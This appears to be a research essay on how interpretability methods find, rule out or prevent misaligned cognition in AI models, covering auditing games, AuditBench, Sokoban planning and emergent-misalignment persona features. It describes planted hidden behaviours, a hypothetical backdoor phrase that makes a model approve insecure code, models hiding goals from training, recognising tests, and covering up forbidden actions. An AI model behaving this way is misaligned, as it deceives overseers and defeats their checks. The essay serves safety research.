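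A rival explanation that survives all of these tests may not matter for every purpose. Two explanations that place the same algorithm in different neurons predict the same answers, so either can be used to forecast what the network will do. But an engineer who wants to remove a behaviour has to know which neurons to change, because changing the wrong ones could leave it in place.

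## What each approach can show about misaligned cognition

Engineers can only remove harmful behaviour that someone has noticed, and misaligned cognition is easy to miss because a network's outputs may look fine even when its computation is harmful. People might want to find a harmful computation that nobody expected, show that a network contains none, or prevent one from forming during training, and each task needs different evidence. One confirmed example is enough for the first task, so a tool that usually fails can still be worth using. Showing absence requires accounting for every part of the network and every input that could trigger the computation. Prevention does not require understanding the network, but nobody would know whether it had worked without a way to find the harmful computation or rule it out.

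### Searching for a planted motivation

Researchers can test methods for finding hidden motivations by planting one in a model and having someone else look for it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a game in which an auditor investigates a model and wins by working out its hidden motivation. The company trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have one such motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. In earlier rounds of the game, some interpretability tools helped auditors win by letting them trace the habits to the training data behind them. This may not work in practice, since the data responsible for a real case of misalignment might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible.

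In the 2026 experiment, the auditors were AI agents and had no access to that training data. Some of them had a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, which consists of two more copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a short text. The other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone, and the pair is trained to make the rebuilt activation accurate. Auditors with this tool found the motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

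Even a 13% success rate is useful, because ten attempts would have a 75% chance of including at least one success if they were independent. But the auditor would still have to pick the right answer out of many wrong ones, and the tool's texts can be false. For example, one included the false claim that a transcript contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that training does not directly reward the texts for being faithful. Like a probe, the tool shows at best which information is present, not which information the model uses. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many texts and tries to confirm them by other methods.

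The company has also used the tool on models in which nobody had planted anything. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the texts indicated 16% of the time that Claude recognised that it was being tested, although Claude never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a well-known coding benchmark and under 1% in ordinary use, so it is unlikely that the tool produces this result regardless of context. This discovery about unspoken computation matters because a model that recognises tests may behave differently outside them.

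A single planted motivation is a narrow basis for comparing methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They trained half the models on conversations that showed the behaviour and the other half on invented documents that described it, then trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The table gives the share of investigations in which one of the guesses was right.

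| What the agent could use | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5 |
| Chat, plus continuations of raw text | 58.0 |
| Chat, plus samples of what the model expects a user to write | 53.2 |
| Chat, plus replies with a forced opening | 51.6 |
| Chat, plus replies steered towards honesty | 22.3 |

In the second, third and fourth rows, a helper model wrote varied prompts for the agent. Marks and colleagues had already used the two best of these prompting methods in 2025 to audit a language model for a hidden objective. Tools that read or change activations did worse. Among models trained on documents, they helped only with those given the milder training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

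This is a poor result for interpretability, but the comparison favours prompting because the right question can reveal every planted behaviour in the model's answers. A motive that had not yet affected any answer would be a better test of methods that examine the model's internals. The investigating agent also contributed to the poor result. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that produced accurate evidence by themselves often failed to help the agent, because it used them too little, could not separate signal from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a hypothesis.

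### Planning that nobody trained for

Planted aims cannot show whether ordinary training produces goal-directed computation. Two studies looked for such computation in agents trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes around a grid and onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The agents learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which means they received rewards but no model of what each move does and no procedure for planning.

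Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, counted an agent as planning only if it forms possible sequences of moves, evaluates them by their predicted results, and lets them influence what it does. They trained probes to read, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it. The probes' readings, drawn on the board as arrows, formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and changed when one proved blocked. They became more accurate when the agent was made to wait five steps before moving.

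They then showed, by editing the plans, that the plans influence what the agent does. In 200 levels with a short and a long route to the boxes, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route and pointed the agent towards the long one. With edits to the last layer, the agent took the long route 98.8% of the time. In similar levels where a box had a short and a long route to its target, the figure was 80.6%. Random edits of similar size worked on average 28% of the time in the first set of levels and 4% in the second.

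In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out from the weights how a network of the same design builds such plans. The network has 96 channels, each a grid with one activation per square, and 59 of them hold the plan. High activation in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The weights copy this activation to the next square along, which extends the route. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which travel back along the route and erase a dead end. Where two routes compete for a box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

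Directly editing the channels for the agent's own path changed its next move as intended 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits based on a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also relied on channels that only correlate with the plan.

This search selects the route that is completed first, which is not quite what the training reward measured. The agent lost 0.1 points per step, so the reward favoured short solutions, but the activations do not represent a route's length. The search favours short routes because their two ends meet first. If each end grows by one square per update, a six-square route is complete after three updates and a ten-square route after five, by which time the shorter one has taken over. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent choose the longer of two routes.

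Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a 2019 term for a trained system that pursues a goal through internal search. That seems right in a modest sense. The network does search, and researchers found that its learned preference differs from its reward in a way that would be hard to notice from how it plays. But the difference is harmless, and the network's goal of getting boxes onto targets is the one the developers wanted. The researchers also had good reasons to look for planning, since earlier work had shown that such agents improve with extra time to compute. And a plan for a grid is easy to recognise when the network stores it as a grid. We shouldn't expect a language model to store its plans in such a recognisable form.

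### The persona behind emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit starts to behave badly in general. Researchers first saw it in early 2025, after they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced it by fine-tuning models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

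To find out why fine-tuning had made GPT-4o misaligned, the researchers compared the model's activations before and after the fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and averaged each feature's activity over 44 questions. They picked 1,000 features whose activity had risen, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The feature with the strongest effect was one they call the toxic persona feature. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed them.

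*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering in the opposite direction returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

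This is probably the best case so far for discovery as a way to understand misaligned cognition in a large model. Someone choosing concepts in advance for a model that gives car advice would be unlikely to have listed a toxic persona. But discovery was used here to explain a problem that people had already seen in the model's answers. The method requires a version of the model from before the problem appeared and a set of questions that bring the problem out, so it cannot be used to search for behaviour that nobody has noticed. It comes closer to finding something new when the feature is used to monitor models for misalignment. Wang and colleagues report that the feature's activity separated the misaligned models they studied from the aligned ones, and sometimes revealed that a training procedure caused misalignment before their tests of the model's answers did.

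### What an imposed algorithm can rule out

Knowing which algorithm was imposed on a network is not enough to show that misaligned cognition is absent. The algorithm rules out only the computations that its residual channel cannot carry, and training enforces it only on the inputs that training covers.

Suppose a company uses a model with a concept module to approve or reject changes to its software. The model scores each answer by adding the contributions of named concepts to a remainder that people cannot read. For one change that contains a security hole, the named concepts, including one for security holes, give "reject" a lead of 2 points over "approve". On every input in training and testing, the remainder shifts the lead by at most 0.5 points, so the named concepts decide the answer. But when a change contains a certain unusual phrase, the remainder shifts the lead by 3 points towards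 "approve". If this change contains that phrase, the model approves it by 1 point, and no earlier measurement would have revealed the risk.

If the design instead set a hard limit, so that the unreadable residual channel could never shift the lead by more than 1, the channel could not reverse this decision, whatever the input. It could still reverse closer decisions, such as one with a lead of 0.6. Developers therefore need to know the largest effect the channel could have before they can rule out interference. The average contribution that Madsen and colleagues report for Steerling-8B's concepts does not provide that maximum.

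Even a perfect limit would leave the named concepts open to interference. The earlier layers determine how active each concept is, and they could set the security-hole concept to 0 whenever the phrase appears. The final sum would still be exact. Anyone who checked it would correctly conclude that the model approved the change because the concept was inactive, but would mistake sabotage for an honest error. Leakage is another way to interfere with the named concepts.

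Interchange intervention training has the same weakness, since even its strict version constrains the unmapped parts of the network only on inputs like those in training. In process supervision, nearly the whole network is a residual channel, so good written steps can rule out a harmful plan only if the model would have to write it down to carry it out.

### What a discovered algorithm can rule out

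Discovering a network's algorithm can rule out harmful computation only in the parts of the network and on the inputs that the description covers. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the Sokoban network but could find no pattern in 21 of them. Those 21 may still contribute to solving puzzles. When the researchers stopped the 37 channels outside the plan, which include the 21, from carrying information over from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 10.5%.

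Suppose one of the 21 channels responds to an arrangement of walls found in one puzzle in 10,000 and makes the agent push a box into a corner where it can never be moved again. The claim that the network never sabotages a puzzle would then be false, even if every label on the other 75 channels and the account of how the plan grows were right. Testing might not reveal this, because a sample of 10,000 random puzzles has a 37% chance of not including the arrangement.

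How researchers arrive at a description affects what they can rule out with it. The weights are the same for every input, so an account based on them also applies to puzzles that nobody has tried, as long as no unexamined part of the network interferes. Descriptions based on activations have been checked only on the inputs that researchers used. Taufeeque and colleagues draw this contrast between their own work and the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which each explanation holds only for one prompt. Similarly, a persona feature's inactivity on 44 questions is only weak evidence that it would stay inactive on others.

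Nobody has yet described a language model's weights completely enough to rule out a hidden goal. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. That risk is greatest when looking for hidden goals, because a search that finds nothing looks much the same whether the network is harmless or the search missed the relevant part.

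### Preventing a goal or hiding it

Imposed structure could prevent an unwanted goal by cutting off the information it would have to respond to or by blocking its effect on the output. In the glucose network, which is wired like the simulator's equations, training cannot make a module respond to information that never reaches it. Process supervision can also remove the incentive to game later results.

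The claim that structure leaves less room for unwanted goals is weaker when the structure covers only part of the network, because such goals may need very little room. Sheshadri and colleagues planted hidden behaviours in a model with 70 billion weights by adding adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and leaving the original weights unchanged. Wang and colleagues could make GPT-4o broadly malicious by adding a single direction to its activations in one layer. A residual channel with thousands of dimensions has space for many such directions.

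Imposed structure can also hide a goal. Training reduces whatever the loss measures, but the network can often keep the computation that produced it. Google's accident with written reasoning is one example, and *AuditBench* contains another. Many of its models confessed to their hidden behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. Confessions became much rarer, but all the models still showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. Training against confession is not the same as imposing an algorithm, but it puts similar pressure on what a model writes about itself.

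*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), makes the general case for this worry. Penalising bad behaviour in training could produce a model that still pursues reward but has become better at avoiding the penalty. A model with an ambitious long-term goal might look even more aligned, because looking aligned in evaluations would help it to be deployed widely.

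The same could happen inside a concept module. If developers penalised activity in a concept named "deception", training could lower the penalty by making the model more honest or by moving the same information into unnamed concepts. In the second case, the developers would have made matters worse, because the variable they were watching would no longer activate when the model was deceptive.

The case for prevention is therefore strong where a design cuts off information or limits an effect, but weak where training only rewards a readable sign of good conduct. A general language model needs broad access to information, so the stronger constraints are likely to reduce its capability most. Discovery leaves training unconstrained and can help only after a problem has begun. That may be enough for some problems. After training on insecure code caused emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues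 removed it by training the model further on about 200 harmless examples, although they tested the result with the same kind of questions that had revealed the problem.

### A concept named "deception"

Developers who want to watch for deception need a variable that tracks the model's own intent. The labels for Steerling-8B's concepts came from a language model and a smaller network that saw only passages of text. For a concept named "deception", such labels would depend on what a passage is about or openly portrays:

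| What the model writes | Label from the text alone | Is the model deceiving the reader? |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate essay on con artists | Deception | No |
| A story whose hero lies to a guard | Deception | No |
| "All tests passed", after it saw them fail | No deception | Yes |
| "All tests passed", after a faulty program reported success | No deception | No, it is mistaken |

The last two sentences are identical, so no label based on the sentence alone can separate them. A model that learned these labels perfectly would have a "deception" concept that misses the lie and responds to the essay. Better annotators would not solve this, because the two cases differ in what the model had seen and why it wrote the sentence.

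A discovered feature can have the same problem, since researchers usually name it after the texts that activate it. But the results on personas suggest that topic and intent are not entirely separate in language models. The features that Vetter and colleagues connected with stories about villains also control how the model answers. A model learns from text by and about many kinds of people, and may use the same feature to represent a villain in a story and to answer as a villain would. If so, activity in that feature would be alarming in a reply about test results but not in a story.

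To tell intent from topic, researchers could compare cases in which the model writes the same words. A variable that tracks deception should be active when the model has seen the tests fail and writes that they passed, but not when a faulty program misled it into writing the same thing. It should be inactive when the model sees the tests fail and reports the failure, since otherwise the variable may only record that they failed. Lowering the variable should also make the model more likely to admit the failure. A variable that passed all these checks for software tests might still not track other lies, so researchers would have to repeat the checks on other subjects.

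A direction's name alone is a poor guide to what steering with it will reveal. The honesty steering in *AuditBench* used a direction computed from pairs of honest and dishonest replies, and it made the investigating agent less successful. The direction may still have been related to honesty, since poorly steered replies may have distracted the agent. But the result shows that a direction derived from examples of honesty need not reveal what a model is hiding.

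### Tools for now and a bet on complete explanation

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team turned away from its long-term aim of understanding networks fully. The team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It concentrates on detecting misaligned computation that a model does not put into words, and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Recent Claude models and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating such incidents want to know what the model was computing at the time.

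Process supervision also becomes less able to rule out misaligned reasoning as models need to write less of their reasoning down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic already monitors models using tools that translate activations into text, but does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

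Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), moving from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solutions it can measure. This change makes sense for finding harmful computations, because a partial tool can find some of them and people can check what it finds. It helps much less with showing that a network has no harmful computations, because they could be in the parts the tool leaves out.

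Some researchers still think much fuller understanding is within reach. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. In the image classifier that he and others studied years ago, almost no neuron in the last layer seemed interpretable. He finds that at least 99% of them are after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. He offers this as a working hypothesis, and if it holds for language models, it would remove a major obstacle. But knowing what each neuron represents is not enough to identify the algorithm. In the Sokoban network, researchers also had to work out how the weights connect the channels before they could explain how it plans.

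ARC's approach relies on explanations that a computer could find and use. *Returning to ARC* describes a plan to explain mechanistically why a network behaves as it does in training, use that explanation to predict its behaviour elsewhere, and turn the predictions into a better training loss. An explanation might show that a model gives truthful answers only when it classifies its situation as training. The plan aims to rule out and prevent misaligned behaviour as well as find it.

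Such an explanation could reveal misbehaviour that is too rare for testing to find reliably. Suppose a model misbehaves only when three internal switches are on together, and each is on for one input in 1,000. If the switches are independent, the misbehaviour occurs on one input in a billion, and a test of a million inputs has a 99.9% chance of missing it. Someone who knew the mechanism could calculate this rate by multiplying the three probabilities. But if all three switches respond to the same phrase, the misbehaviour occurs on one input in 1,000, so the explanation also has to capture how the switches depend on each other. A real network would have a vast number of such dependencies.

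The plan assumes that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which ARC's director thinks very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so that if training can produce a network, a similar search can explain it. The director thinks this second assumption is less than 50% likely to hold, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The post presents the work as a backup in case existing methods of alignment and control fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and puts the probability of such a failure at 20% to 30%.

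The argument for the second assumption is that mathematicians have reliably explained by hand the phenomena they found by hand. This is some encouragement, but people tend to notice phenomena that are simple enough to describe, and training does not select for simplicity in the same way. It took several teams to explain even the small networks that combine permutations, and the explanation may be incomplete. Still, an advantage of the approach is that its failure could be visible. ARC's director thinks there is a significant chance that, if it does not work, the organisation will learn this within 6 to 12 months.
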